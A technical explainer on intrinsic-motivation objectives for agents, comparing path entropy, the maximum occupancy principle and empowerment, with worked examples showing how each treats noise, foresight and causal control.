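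Another exception arises when the entropy covers only some of the variables. For example, a coin under a cup has already landed heads or tails, but an observer who records only what is visible gains 1 bit only when the agent lifts the cup. The chance of future surprise therefore depends on where the agent is, even if the noise in the full system is uniform. The recorded variables do not form a Markov process, in which the present state contains everything relevant to the next one, so each term in the sum must depend on the whole recorded history.

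Kappen suggests that this may explain two of the more striking demonstrations, in which discs used a tool and cooperated to pull a string, but not those with the particle or the pole. It may not explain the disc demonstrations either, because Wissner-Gross and Freer measure the diversity of paths over all of the system's degrees of freedom, and their derivation treats the path as a first-order Markov chain.

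Hiding variables from the agent is different from leaving them out of the entropy it maximises. In *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Savas, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) studied an agent that sees its surroundings imperfectly and tries to make its true path hard for an outside observer to predict. They proved that the maximum path entropy for such an agent is no higher than for one that sees everything.

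The last exception concerns continuous time. As the steps shrink, path entropy diverges and no longer has a well-defined value. One can instead compare the system's motion with a reference motion that has the same noise but a different drift. If u is the difference between the two drifts, the *relative entropy* between the two sets of paths is

K(x₀) = ½ × average of ∫ u²/ν dt

in natural units. This does depend on the starting point, so its slope could provide a force. But Wissner-Gross and Freer did not specify a reference motion, and without one the formula gives no particular force. The noise ν is also in the denominator here, so for a given u, more noise *lowers* the quantity.

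### What later work measures instead

Wissner-Gross and Freer do not appear to have published a reply. Their formula is still in use, and *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) describes it as driving agents away from constraints.

An earlier application shows how a simulation can produce such a force even when the noise is uniform. Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2017), in *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour*, filled a square with 800 agents that each sampled random future paths. As the paths grew longer, the agents formed short chains, then a labyrinth, then a pattern of cells. But the simulation estimated how improbable each path was from how widely its points were spread, rather than calculating it, and a path that ran into another agent usually spread less.

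Equally probable paths can differ in spread. In four fair hops along a line, going right every time and alternating right and left each have a probability of 1/16, but the positions after each hop have a variance of 1.25 on the straight path and 0.25 on the alternating one. A force based on spread favours first steps that lead to long, unobstructed paths. That may be a sensible way to avoid crowds, but the force is not the slope of path entropy, so the patterns do not refute Kappen.

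Other models avoid Kappen's objection because the futures they count are not generated by noise. In *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, all available paths are equally likely, so path entropy depends on how many there are, and that number can differ from place to place. *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (Turner, 2023) simulates flocking agents that choose among five moves at each step. Each agent looks six steps ahead through a tree of its own possible moves, predicts what it would see at every point, and chooses the next move whose branch has the most varied views. In the basic model, the agent assumes that its neighbours will keep flying straight, so all the variety it predicts comes from its own possible moves.

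Turner then added random turns to the agents' predictions of their neighbours. In each agent's calculation these turns were exogenous, since they did not depend on its own moves. They still changed its behaviour, because what an agent sees depends jointly on its own position and its neighbours' positions and does not split into independent parts. As the noise increased to turns of 5 to 7 degrees per step, the flock became slightly better aligned. It became disordered only at around 45 degrees. Turner attributes the improvement to more realistic predictions, since real neighbours do not fly perfectly straight.

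### When entropy and control rank states the same way

Uniform noise can also make entropy a reliable guide to control. In *C-STEP*, Daubt and Redder (2026) sought a measure of safety for mobile robots, which move through continuous space. Without noise, even the smallest difference between two actions produces a distinguishable result, so a robot's empowerment is infinite everywhere and can't be used to compare states.

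They add a small Gaussian disturbance W, with the same variance ε² everywhere, to the state that the robot's action would produce. If g(s, A) is that state, the disturbed state is S̃' = g(s, A) + W. Once we know the starting state and the action, only W remains uncertain. Hence

I(A; S̃' | s) = h(S̃' | s) − ½ log₂(2πeε²)

where h is *differential entropy*, the version of entropy for continuous quantities. The subtracted term is the same for every state and action. The same way of choosing actions therefore maximises both sides, and ranking states by maximum entropy gives the same order as ranking them by empowerment.

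This is exact for noise of any strength, provided that h refers to the disturbed state. Daubt and Redder's formula uses the undisturbed state, which is only an approximation for small ε. For example, suppose one starting point lets a robot reach any position in an interval 1 metre long, and another lets it reach two half-metre intervals 10 metres apart. Without noise, the two have the same maximum entropy because the total length is the same. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 metre, the robot has less than 0.17 bits of control from the first starting point and about 1 bit from the second, where an observer can still tell which interval it chose.

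Without noise, Daubt and Redder's measure becomes the logarithm of the volume that the robot can reach without a collision. They multiplied a navigation reward by this measure and trained simulated drones to fly past obstacles. On 100 maps, the most cautious drone succeeded 99% of the time and took 7.63 seconds to clear the obstacle, compared with 82% and 6.56 seconds for a drone trained on the navigation reward alone. These experiments were preliminary and included no significance tests or comparisons with other safety methods.

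Daubt and Redder expect their implementation to work with random dynamics too, because it needs only a simulator. The code would run, but the equivalence holds only if the noise is uniform. Strong draughts in a corridor would scatter the simulated end points and make the reachable volume look larger, so the drone could receive a higher safety score where it was harder to steer.

Kappen's result and this one both rest on an entropy that is the sum of a controllable part and a constant. Subtracting the constant leaves the part the drone controls through its actions, but it leaves zero for Kappen's system, which has no actions.

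### A procedure for classifying noise

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is rewarded for the entropy of its sensor readings. Traffic is equally loud everywhere in the flat, a fan blows dust around in the kitchen, and the robot has a horn that startles the cat. We can classify each source as follows.

1. List the variables that the objective counts, and note whether it measures the next state, a later state or a whole path. If the robot has no microphone, the traffic drops out here.
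2. Fix a state and an action, and calculate the entropy of the next state. If it is zero for every combination, there is no noise, and the entropy of the next state measures control.
3. Keep the state and change the action. If the entropy changes, the action affects the noise. Sounding the horn makes the cat's next position less predictable, so the objective rewards the horn.
4. Keep the action and change the state. If the entropy changes, the noise depends on place, and it matters if the robot can influence how often it goes there. The fan rewards time in the kitchen.
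5. If the entropy is the same throughout, as with the traffic, check how the noise builds up. For a later state, fix a whole series of actions and compare again, since unstable dynamics can amplify uniform kicks. For state-occupancy entropy, also check whether the noise varies over time.
6. Check whether the robot can affect how long the reward continues. If a flat battery ends it, even the traffic gives the robot a reason to stay charged.

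## Testing whether foresight keeps an occupancy-maximising agent away from noise

An agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle with β above zero gets a little extra reward from every step in a noisy place. But noise can also stop the agent from steering, so it may fail to reach food, and once it starves it has no more actions to vary. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues answer the noise objection by arguing that an agent that looks far enough ahead will keep out of noise that threatens its future. They tested this by simulating several worlds with a noisy region.

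The formulas use natural logarithms, so entropy is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). An agent that picks each of nine actions with equal probability receives a reward of ln 9, or 2.20 nats, per step.

### A room where steering fails

The simplest of these worlds is a grid of four connected rooms, each five squares by five, with food in one corner of every room. The agent can move in eight directions or stay put. It uses one unit of energy per step and dies when it runs out. In the bottom right room, its actions have no effect, and its next position is random, with its current square and each neighbouring square equally likely. In the middle of that room, the noise amounts to 2.20 nats per step, as much as the agent could earn by varying its actions.

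Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues measured the share of time the agent spent in the noisy room. This share rose with β and fell as the discount factor γ rose. With β at 0.3, the room could attract or repel the agent, depending on γ.

The room is noisy, but an agent can also starve in it. One visit to the food fills the agent's 100-unit tank. If the doors were shut, an agent that drifted off the food square would take 56 steps on average to drift back, and some of these trips would last long enough to empty the tank. The far-sighted agents may therefore have been avoiding starvation rather than noise, and this simulation cannot separate the two explanations.

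### A cart and a quadruped

A second simulation uses a cart that balances a pole on a short track. The agent dies if the pole tilts more than 36 degrees or the cart reaches either end. The agent can push the cart hard or gently in either direction, or not push at all. On the right half of the track, each push fails with probability η, and the cart then moves as if the agent had done nothing.

Agents spent more time on the right as β rose, whatever the value of η. They had a discount factor of 0.99, which corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead, or two seconds of simulated time. Even with this foresight, the time they spent on the noisy side shortened their lives considerably for some combinations of β and η.

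With β at 1, the time on the right was longest at an intermediate failure rate. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a form of stochastic resonance, but there is a simpler explanation. The result of a push has no entropy if the push always works or always fails. At η = ½, each push has two equally likely results, worth ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the options are otherwise equal, the four noisy pushes and doing nothing are together worth as much as nine reliable actions. As η approaches 1, the agent loses both this bonus and its ability to balance the pole.

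With β at 0, the agents spent less and less time on the right as pushes became less reliable. They got no reward for noise, so the drop shows how strongly foresight alone steers them away from it.

The quadruped experiment is the most informative because the danger of the noise varies while its reward stays the same. A simulated four-legged robot walks on an open plain and dies if its torso drops too low or rises too high. In one half of the plain, a coin toss shifts each of the 27 numbers that describe its posture and movement up or down by a fixed percentage. A coin toss has the same entropy however far apart its two results are, so a 1% shift gives the robot the same reward as a 7% shift.

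When the shifts were 1%, robots with β at 0 showed no clear preference between the two halves, while those with a positive β preferred the noisy one. At 5% and 7%, the noise could more easily make a robot fall, and robots with a zero or small β kept to the quiet half. Raising β also drew robots towards the noise at these levels, with little effect on how long they survived. The discount factor was 0.999, so the robots looked about 1,000 steps ahead and still sought out noise that was too weak to hurt them.

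### How much foresight it takes

A smaller example gives an exact threshold. Suppose an agent must commit to one of two regions, each with nine actions. In the safe region, every action has a deterministic result and the agent never dies. In the noisy region, every action sends the agent to one of nine places at random, and it dies with probability 0.05 at each step. Let α = 1 and β = 0.3.

In the safe region the agent earns ln 9 at every step, so

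V_safe = ln 9 / (1 − γ)

In the noisy region each step has ten possible results: nine places, each with probability 0.95/9, and death, with probability 0.05. Their entropy H is 2.286 nats. This is slightly *more* than the 2.197 nats of nine equally likely places without the risk, because death counts as one more outcome. The agent survives each step with probability 0.95, so

V_noisy = (ln 9 + βH) / (1 − 0.95γ)

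The two values are equal when

γ = βH / (βH + 0.05 ln 9) = 0.686 / (0.686 + 0.110) ≈ 0.862

Below this value the noisy region is worth more, and above it the safe region is. The last column of the table shows what happens if the same noise never kills the agent.

| Discount factor γ | Safe region | Noise with a 5% risk of death | Noise without risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.4 nats | 5.5 nats | 5.7 nats |
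| 0.8 | 11.0 nats | 12.0 nats | 14.3 nats |
| 0.9 | 22.0 nats | 19.9 nats | 28.6 nats |
| 0.99 | 219.7 nats | 48.5 nats | 285.6 nats |

The reply by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues is correct for lethal noise. However small the risk of death, the agent prefers safety once its discount factor γ is close enough to 1. The change is gradual because an optimal agent still varies its choices. At γ = 0.9, it would enter the lethal region about 13% of the time.

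The agent may need a lot of foresight, though. With β at 1 and a death risk of 1% per step, the threshold rises to just over 0.990, slightly above the standard setting of 0.99 in the four-room simulations. At that standard setting, an agent would choose the noisy region about 16 times as often as the safe one, so it would usually give up an endless life for one that lasts 100 steps on average.

If the noise carries no risk, no amount of foresight keeps the agent away from it. The noisy region then has 1.3 times the value of the safe one at every discount factor γ. Foresight strengthens the preference, because the agent gives more weight to future noise. At γ = 0.5 the agent picks the noisy region about twice as often as the safe one, and at γ = 0.9 about 377 times as often.

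The same happens if both regions are equally dangerous. If each killed the agent with probability 0.05 per step, the agent would prefer the noisy one at every discount factor, because that region would carry no extra danger to avoid.

Noise that doesn't kill the agent can also deter it by taking away other options, but only if it takes away enough of them. Suppose β is 1 and the harmless noisy region has just two buttons, neither of which does anything. The agent earns ln 2 + ln 9 = 2.89 nats per step there, compared with 2.20 nats in the safe region, where it has nine working actions. It therefore prefers the noisy region, however far ahead it looks.

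### Why the agent minds dying

The agent in this example avoids death because a dead agent has only one action and so earns nothing. This avoidance depends on how the modeller describes death.

Suppose we gave the dead agent nine actions that have no effect. It could choose among them at random forever and earn ln 9 at every step, the same as a living agent in the safe region. Dying would then lose it no reward relative to staying in the safe region, and the noisy region would be worth more than the safe one at every discount factor. The principle already rewards a living agent for actions that have no effect, so the modeller has to decide that such actions stop counting at death.

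*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* argues that occupancy-maximising agents appear goal-directed only because a "survival instinct" is implicit in how the model divides the world into actions and states. On this view, the claim that foresight keeps the agent away from noise relies on a constraint that keeps the agent alive, which the entropy objective does not supply by itself.

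A comparison by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues supports this reading. They simulated an agent rewarded for choosing as evenly as possible among its available actions, with no bonus for having more of them. Under that rule, a dead agent with one action gets the same perfect score as a living agent that picks evenly among nine. The simulated agent wandered at random and soon died. They use this result to argue for counting available actions, which is reasonable, but it also shows how much of the occupancy-maximising agent's caution comes from the list of actions the modeller writes down for each state.

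### The fence and the pet

The pet experiment by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues doesn't model energy or death, so it comes close to the case of noise without risk. They called the agent altruistic because, with β at 1, it gave up some variety in its own actions to leave the fence open for the pet.

The arena is five squares by five, and a closed fence blocks the middle column, which leaves the pet ten squares. At each step the pet moves to a neighbouring square or stays put, with every option equally likely. Over a long run, its movement averages 1.67 nats of entropy per step behind the fence and 1.95 nats when it can use the whole arena. An open fence therefore gives the agent about 0.28 more nats per step on average.

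The agent gains more than it loses by leaving the lever alone. The lever, which works the fence, stands in a corner where the agent has four other actions. A fifth action adds at most ln 5 − ln 4, or 0.22 nats, and only on the steps the agent spends in that corner.

A pet with a goal is a harder test for the altruism claim than one that moves at random. Suppose the pet has a bed on the far side of the fence, and it walks straight there and sleeps when the fence is open but paces at random when the fence is closed. The sleeping pet is predictable and earns the agent nothing, while the pacing pet earns it 1.67 nats per step, so the agent has a reason to keep the fence closed.

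The agent is rewarded for the pet's unpredictability, whether or not that unpredictability reflects freedom. The original interpretation still has some merit, because opening the fence does give the simulated pet more options. The pet picks evenly among the moves open to it, so it becomes less predictable as it gains freedom, but that link is specific to this particular pet.

### Whether people like noise too

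Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also defend their approach by accepting some attraction to noise. They treat variability as part of behaviour, rather than as a means to reward or a failure to maximise it. They acknowledge that an agent with the right combination of β and γ could get stuck in front of a noisy television. They see this as consistent with evidence that people sometimes prefer such noise, citing an early version of a human experiment.

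Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) published the final version as *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*. They recruited 63 people and analysed the results of 57. Participants moved through a network of images by choosing one of three discs under each image, and had to find a goal image five times. The three goals were worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and one was far easier to reach than the others. The value of that goal was chosen at random for each participant.

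Part of the network worked like a noisy television. Under one image, one of the discs led at random to any of 50 other images. Under each of those, two discs led to another random image from the same set, and the third always led back out. People could leave with one press, so this was close to harmless noise.

During the first search, participants spent more time among the random images in the second half than in the first. Later, those who had found only the 2-franc goal searched longest and spent the largest share of their time among the random images. Their searches did not get shorter from the second round to the fifth. Some participants kept visiting the random images after finding the 4-franc goal, when they had nothing more to gain.

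When Modirshanechi and colleagues later asked participants to draw how the images were connected, 30 of the 57 correctly drew the whole route from the dead ends to the last image before the goal, so the participants weren't simply lost.

This is good evidence that people can be drawn to a random part of their surroundings and stay interested in it, but weaker evidence for the maximum occupancy principle, because the attraction depended on how much money participants could still hope to find and the principle has no term for money. It would predict the same interest in noise from all three groups, unless money changed what they could do later.

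Modirshanechi and colleagues also found that a drive for novelty explained the choices better than a drive for information gain or surprise. An image is more novel the less often a person has seen it. The occupancy reward for a random transition depends only on the transition's probabilities, so it does not change with repeated visits. The random part also contained 50 of the 58 non-goal images, so someone who liked unfamiliar images would have had reason to go there even if the transitions had been predictable.

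A theory of behaviour should allow for distraction by noise if people are in fact distracted. But that distraction is a poor reason to build noise into a definition of what agents aim for, because people might be better off without it. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe participants' persistent exploration of the random part as suboptimal, since a participant could in principle have worked out its structure and lost interest.

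### When there is something to learn

In the five-state example from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, a far-sighted agent does not prefer information to noise, even though information could be useful later. With equal weights, an optimal agent chooses TEST, which reveals the hidden bit, only one time in three, and otherwise takes the random draw.

The discount factor makes no difference to this result. All the end states are equally final, so there is no later reward for foresight to weigh. The chance of choosing TEST depends only on the weights:

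P(TEST) = 1 / (1 + 2^(β/α))

With α = 1, this gives one third when β is 1, about 45% when β is 0.3, and still only one half when β is 0. Without the reward for noise, the agent is indifferent between learning the bit and not learning it, because nothing else in the objective rewards knowledge.

We can also measure the loss by how often someone who sees the record of one run can correctly name the hidden bit. If the agent had always chosen TEST, they would always be right. With the optimal occupancy agent, they know the bit a third of the time and otherwise guess, so they are right two times in three.

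An agent could still come to value information if its objective took account of what it believes. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, from September 2026, extends the principle to an agent that sees only part of the world's state. The agent keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible value of the hidden part, and updates it with every observation. The noise term becomes the joint entropy of the next visible state and the next belief.

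The simulated world is a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Food appears and disappears at random, and the agent can tell whether a source is full only by standing on it. The occupancy agent was compared with one based on *active inference*, a theory in which agents seek preferred states and try to reduce their uncertainty. When the two were matched for randomness of action and had similar lifespans, the occupancy agent travelled between the sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times.

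These simulations set β to zero, so they don't test how the new noise term affects behaviour. Its formula does allow some predictions, including one improvement. Static that affects only the sensor would earn the agent nothing, even with β at 1. Away from a food source, the agent's sensor reading for that source is a coin toss that carries no information. The reading isn't part of the visible state and doesn't change the belief, so it contributes no entropy.

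The new term also rewards learning. In the hidden-bit example, if the agent considers both values equally likely, it can't predict before choosing TEST which belief it will end up with. That uncertainty is worth ln 2, the same as the random draw's. With equal weights, the agent would now choose TEST half the time instead of a third. But if it could repeat both actions, the random draw would earn this reward every time, while TEST would earn it only once because the agent would then know the bit.

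The agent is still rewarded in full for randomness in the hidden world itself. In the version of the grid where the agent's visits don't affect the food, each source switches between full and empty with probability 0.2 at every step. An agent standing on the source can never predict its next observation with certainty, however long it watches, and with β at 1 it would earn 0.50 nats per step from this randomness. It could earn up to 1.10 more by varying its actions without leaving the corner, because staying put and bumping into either wall count as three different actions. In total it could earn 1.60 nats per step without moving, almost as much as the 1.61 it could earn by wandering around the grid.

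## Excluding noise by measuring control as channel capacity

An occupancy-maximising agent can stand on a food source that switches at random and still earn almost its full reward, although its actions there change nothing. Empowerment counts only the effect of the actions. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, treated the agent as a sender that transmits a message through the world to its own sensors. The action is the signal, the next sensor state is what arrives, and randomness in the world corrupts the message. They defined *empowerment* as the capacity of this channel, which is the most information that any way of choosing actions could get through it:

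E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A;S'|s) = max over p(a) of [H(S'|s) − H(S'|A,s)]

Here S' is what the agent senses next. The last term is the uncontrollable variety, and the formula subtracts it.

In each of the four rooms, pressing the buttons equally often maximises the mutual information, so empowerment is 2 bits in the control room and the mixed room, and zero in the noise room and the dead-button room. An empowerment-maximising agent in the hallway would never enter the noise room, which the occupancy-maximising agent enters 69% of the time. The empowerment-maximising agent would be indifferent between the control room and the much noisier mixed room, because noise lowers empowerment only when it makes the results of different actions harder to tell apart.

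### Buttons that don't quite work

Suppose there are two buttons, and each leads to its own state nine times in ten and to the other button's state one time in ten. By symmetry, pressing each button half the time maximises the information the choice gives about the next state. The next state then has 1 bit of entropy, of which 0.469 bits remain once we know the button, so empowerment is 0.531 bits.

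As the error rate increases, the next state still has 1 bit of entropy, but empowerment falls, reaching zero when the buttons fail half the time. Beyond that point empowerment rises again, and it returns to 1 bit when each button always leads to the other's state, because an agent that knows about the swap can still bring about either state.

Now suppose button one leads to state 1 or state 2, and button two leads to state 2 or state 3, with even odds. If the agent presses both equally often, state 2 turns up half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. The resulting state has 1.5 bits of entropy, and 1 bit remains once we know the button, so empowerment is 0.5 bits. An observer who sees state 1 or state 3 knows which button was pressed, but state 2 is equally likely after either, so the observer can be certain only half the time.

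If button two led to state 3 or state 4 instead, its result would be just as random but would no longer overlap with button one's. Empowerment would then be a full bit. The occupancy score with equal weights is 2 bits in both versions, so the overlap doesn't affect it.

### Finding the best way to choose

Unlike these two examples, many channels are asymmetrical. Suppose a lamp is off, and the agent can either wait, which leaves it off, or flick a faulty switch, which turns it on half the time. Half of all flicks have the same result as waiting, so it isn't obvious how often the agent should flick.

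The usual method is the *Blahut–Arimoto algorithm*, published in 1972. Salge and colleagues describe how to use it for empowerment. The steps below use base-2 logarithms.

1. Start with equal probabilities for all actions. (Other starting values also work, as long as none is zero.)
2. Calculate how likely each outcome is overall, p(s') = Σ p(a) p(s'|a).
3. For each action, calculate how far its own outcomes depart from that overall pattern: d(a) = Σ p(s'|a) log₂[p(s'|a)/p(s')].
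4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the average of d(a), which is the mutual information, has almost stopped changing.

For the faulty switch, the first rounds and the final result are:

| Round | Chance of flicking | d(wait) | d(flick) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 0.415 bits | 0.208 bits | 0.311 bits |
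| 1 | 46.4% | 0.381 bits | 0.244 bits | 0.317 bits |
| 2 | 44.1% | 0.359 bits | 0.271 bits | 0.320 bits |
| Limit | 40% | 0.322 bits | 0.322 bits | 0.322 bits |

At the start, waiting has the higher d, so its probability rises. As the agent waits more often, a dark lamp becomes more common overall and d(wait) falls. The process settles when the two values of d are equal, because shifting probability between the actions then brings no gain. The agent's empowerment over the lamp is 0.322 bits.

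In a deterministic world, the algorithm reaches the channel capacity in one round if it starts with equal probabilities for all actions. For the agent with five buttons and four reachable states, that round lowers the probability of each of the two duplicate buttons from 1/5 to 1/8, which raises the mutual information from 1.92 bits to the maximum of 2.

### Looking several steps ahead

One step is often too short to distinguish a good position from a bad one. *n-step empowerment* is the capacity of the channel from a sequence of n actions to the sensor state at the end:

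E_n(s) = max over p(a₁, …, a_n) of I(A₁, …, A_n; S_n|s)

The agent commits to the whole sequence in advance, so we can treat each sequence as one large action and use the same algorithm. But the number of sequences grows quickly with their length. With five actions, there are 625 four-step sequences and almost ten million ten-step sequences.

We can calculate the hallway's two-step empowerment by counting distinguishable options, assuming that no two rooms share a state. The agent picks a door and then a button, which gives 16 possible sequences. In the control room each button leads to a different state, and in the mixed room each leads to a separate group of states, so each of these rooms adds four options. In the noise room all four buttons give the same distribution over states, so they count as one option, and the dead-button room also counts as one. That makes ten options that an observer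 can tell apart, so empowerment is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Counting all 37 states the agent could end up in would give 5.21 bits.

Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe empowerment as the logarithm of the "effective" number of successor states, which is ten in the hallway. They calculated three-step empowerment in a simulated taxi world, a five-by-five grid where one move in five went in a random direction. The effective number ranged from about 5 to about 16 and was lower in the corners than in the middle. Although the taxi got no reward for carrying passengers, the number also rose near a waiting passenger and, with a passenger on board, near the destination, because the taxi could do something there that it couldn't do elsewhere.

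Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues placed an agent on an endless grid with a single box. The agent can reach 61 squares in five steps, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. If it can push the box and sense where the box is, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, since two routes to the same square may leave the box in different places. If it can push the box but not sense it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, because the agent's effect on the box doesn't reach its sensors.

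### Measuring control and acting on it

Empowerment gives a value to each state, but a value for states is not yet a rule for acting. The usual rule is greedy. For each available action, the agent averages the empowerment of the states it might lead to, and then takes the action with the highest average:

a* = the action a that maximises Σ p(s'|s,a) E(s')

An action that led to the control room or the dead-button room with equal probability would give the agent an average channel capacity of 1 bit, so the agent would prefer a door that always opened onto the control room.

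Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment concerns what the agent *could* do, so the distribution p(a) in its definition is not the policy the agent follows. An agent in the control room has 2 bits of empowerment even if it presses the same button forever, in which case the mutual information between its actual actions and their results is zero.

To measure empowerment for their pendulum controller, Tiomkin and colleagues calculated how much information randomly chosen torques could carry to the pendulum's later state. The controller itself didn't apply random torques. It pushed as hard as it could until the pendulum reached the top, then made only tiny corrections. The upright position scores highly because a push there would make a large difference, even though the controller never makes that push.

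Empowerment rewards an agent for having options, whether or not it uses them, while the principle proposed by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues rewards variety only when the agent acts on it. This difference helps explain why they find empowered agents dull.

### Continuous actions

Many systems have actions and states that vary continuously. The simplest case is a push A to which the world adds independent Gaussian noise:

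S' = A + Z

We need some limit on the agent's strength, because an agent with unlimited strength could space its pushes so far apart that the noise would never confuse them. The standard limit is on the average squared push, called the *power* P. If the noise has variance N, the best distribution of pushes is a Gaussian with variance P, and

E = ½ log₂(1 + P/N)

Let P be 15. Raising the noise variance from 1 to 15 has these effects:

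| Noise variance | Outcome entropy | Noise term | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.05 bits | 2.05 bits | 2 bits |
| 15 | 4.50 bits | 4.00 bits | 0.5 bits |

An agent rewarded for the entropy of its next state would choose the noisier setting because it adds 0.45 bits of entropy, but an empowerment-maximising agent would avoid that setting because it would lose three quarters of its control.

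An agent usually affects several quantities at once, and some respond to its pushes more strongly than others. If we rescale the sensors so that the noise has variance 1 in every direction, the system splits into separate channels. Each channel has a *gain* σ_i, the factor by which it magnifies a push. The agent then divides its power between them:

E = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + σ_i² P_i), where the P_i add up to P

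Salge and colleagues published this formula without the square on σ_i, but the square is needed because a push magnified three times has nine times the variance.

The best division follows a rule called *water-filling*. The agent puts all its power into the strongest channel until more power there would add no more than it would in the next channel, then splits any further power between the two. With gains of 2 and 1, the weaker channel gets nothing until total power P exceeds 0.75. When P is 2.75, the agent puts 1.75 into the stronger channel and 1 into the weaker one, and its empowerment is 2 bits. Putting everything into the stronger channel would give 1.79 bits.

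Because of this sharing, weak and strong agents can prefer different places. Suppose one place has one channel with a gain of 3, and another has two channels with a gain of 2 each. With a power of 1, the first place gives 1.66 bits and the second 1.58. With a power of 4, the first gives 2.60 bits and the second 3.17. Salge and colleagues report a similar reversal for a simulated pendulum. The controller swung the pendulum upright when the motor was weak, but sometimes let it hang when the motor was strong.

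### A system that magnifies everything

Unstable systems are a harder test because they amplify both the agent's influence and the noise. In the earlier pair of systems, the random kicks have variance 1, and the distance from zero doubles at every step in the unstable system and halves in the stable one. Both systems start at zero, and the agent pushes once, with variance 4, at the same time as the first kick. After n steps in the doubling system, the push contributes 4ⁿ to the variance of the position, and the kicks contribute (4ⁿ − 1)/3.

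| Steps | Entropy of position, doubling | Empowerment, doubling | Empowerment, halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 bits | 1.16 bits | 1.16 bits |
| 2 | 4.24 bits | 1.04 bits | 0.42 bits |
| 3 | 5.25 bits | 1.01 bits | 0.13 bits |
| 10 | 12.25 bits | 1.00 bits | 0.00 bits |

In the doubling system, entropy grows by about 1 bit per step indefinitely. An objective that rewarded the entropy of the final position would keep increasing, as if the agent were gaining options. But the effects of the push and the early kicks grow at the same rate, so the push never becomes easier to detect against them, and empowerment levels off at 1 bit.

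Capacity still distinguishes the two systems. In the halving system, the effect of the push fades while new kicks keep arriving, so after ten steps the agent has practically no influence left. The doubling system preserves the effect of an early push, which is a real form of control.

### Correlation without control

The channel's probabilities have to describe what would happen if the agent *chose* each action. Probabilities taken from past behaviour can be badly misleading.

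Suppose it rains on half of all days, and each day's weather matches the previous day's nine times in ten. Someone carries an umbrella exactly when it rains. We can predict tomorrow's weather from today's umbrella with 90% accuracy, so the umbrella and tomorrow's weather share 0.531 bits of information, the same as in the example of two buttons with a 10% error rate. The joint probabilities are also identical, even though pressing a button gives an agent some control over what happens next and carrying an umbrella gives none.

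To tell them apart, we could make the person toss a coin each morning to decide whether to take the umbrella. Rain would then follow half the time whether they took it or not, and the mutual information would be zero. The same experiment with the buttons would still give 0.531 bits. Causality researchers call this an *intervention* and write the resulting probabilities as p(s'|do(a)), where "do" means that we set the action regardless of its usual causes. Salge and colleagues define empowerment as the capacity of this interventional channel.

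Klyubin and colleagues point out that mutual information is symmetric and so has no causal direction, whereas capacity is causal because it requires complete control over the input. Maximising over action distributions does not by itself provide that control. If we gave the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm the observed probabilities of rain with and without the umbrella, it would still return 0.531 bits. In Klyubin and colleagues' model, the actions that define the channel are independent of the state of the world, which rules out the umbrella case.

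The mistake is easy to avoid in a simulator, where we can set the action directly. It is also harmless if the state includes everything that influenced the action. Once we know that it is raining today, the umbrella makes no difference to the forecast. A robot that learns from its own history is more likely to make the mistake. If it always slowed down on wet floors but did not record the wetness, it might conclude that driving slowly causes skids.

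*Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2023) gives an example in which mistaking correlation for control reverses a decision. An ice-cream shop wants to influence its sales. In the model, sales share 0.56 bits of information with the number of people wearing shorts and 0.41 bits with the shop's advertising. Shorts share more information with sales only because warm weather increases both. Intervening on each variable in the model shows that shorts provide 0 bits of control over sales and advertising still provides 0.41.

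Their measure of control, *causal information gain*, is close to the quantity inside empowerment. It starts with the entropy of the outcome in the undisturbed world and subtracts the average entropy after an intervention. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024) shows that the result can be negative. The faulty lamp switch is an example. If nobody touches the switch, the lamp is certain to stay off, so its entropy is zero. If the agent flicks the switch half the time, an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty remains after we know what it did, so the causal information gain is −0.5 bits. Empowerment starts instead from the entropy of the lamp *while* the agent is intervening, which is 0.811 bits. Subtracting the same 0.5 bits gives 0.311 bits, the first value in the Blahut–Arimoto table, and this difference can never be negative.

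### Avoiding an unpredictable neighbour

An experiment from 2013 shows how this kind of agent behaves when the noise comes from another agent. Salge, Glackin and Polani, in *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, simulated two discs, each 30 centimetres across, on a flat surface. At each step the first disc could turn by up to 45 degrees, and it always accelerated in the direction it faced. The discs bounced off each other elastically. The second disc started in a fixed position, and Salge and colleagues compared three versions of it:

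- The *unpredictable* disc turned at random at every step.
- The *predictable* disc moved in a straight line, and the first disc's model included this.
- The *immovable* disc stayed where it was, like a post.

They then calculated the first disc's four-step empowerment at many starting points. The disc had five possible turns at each step, which gave 625 sequences, and they ran each sequence ten times, for a total of 6,250 runs per starting point. For each run they recorded the four turns and the disc's final position and velocity. Only the unpredictable disc could make repeated runs of the same sequence end differently.

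To get from these records to a capacity, Salge and colleagues measured how the turns and the final readings varied together. Write K_aa for the covariance of the turns, K_ss for that of the readings, and K_sa and K_as for the covariances between them. The part of the readings that the turns don't account for has covariance

K_s|a = K_ss − K_sa K_aa⁻¹ K_as

They treated this remainder as noise, rescaled the readings so that the noise was equal in all directions, and allocated the power by water-filling. Earlier fast methods assumed the same noise everywhere, so they could not have accounted for an unpredictable neighbour.

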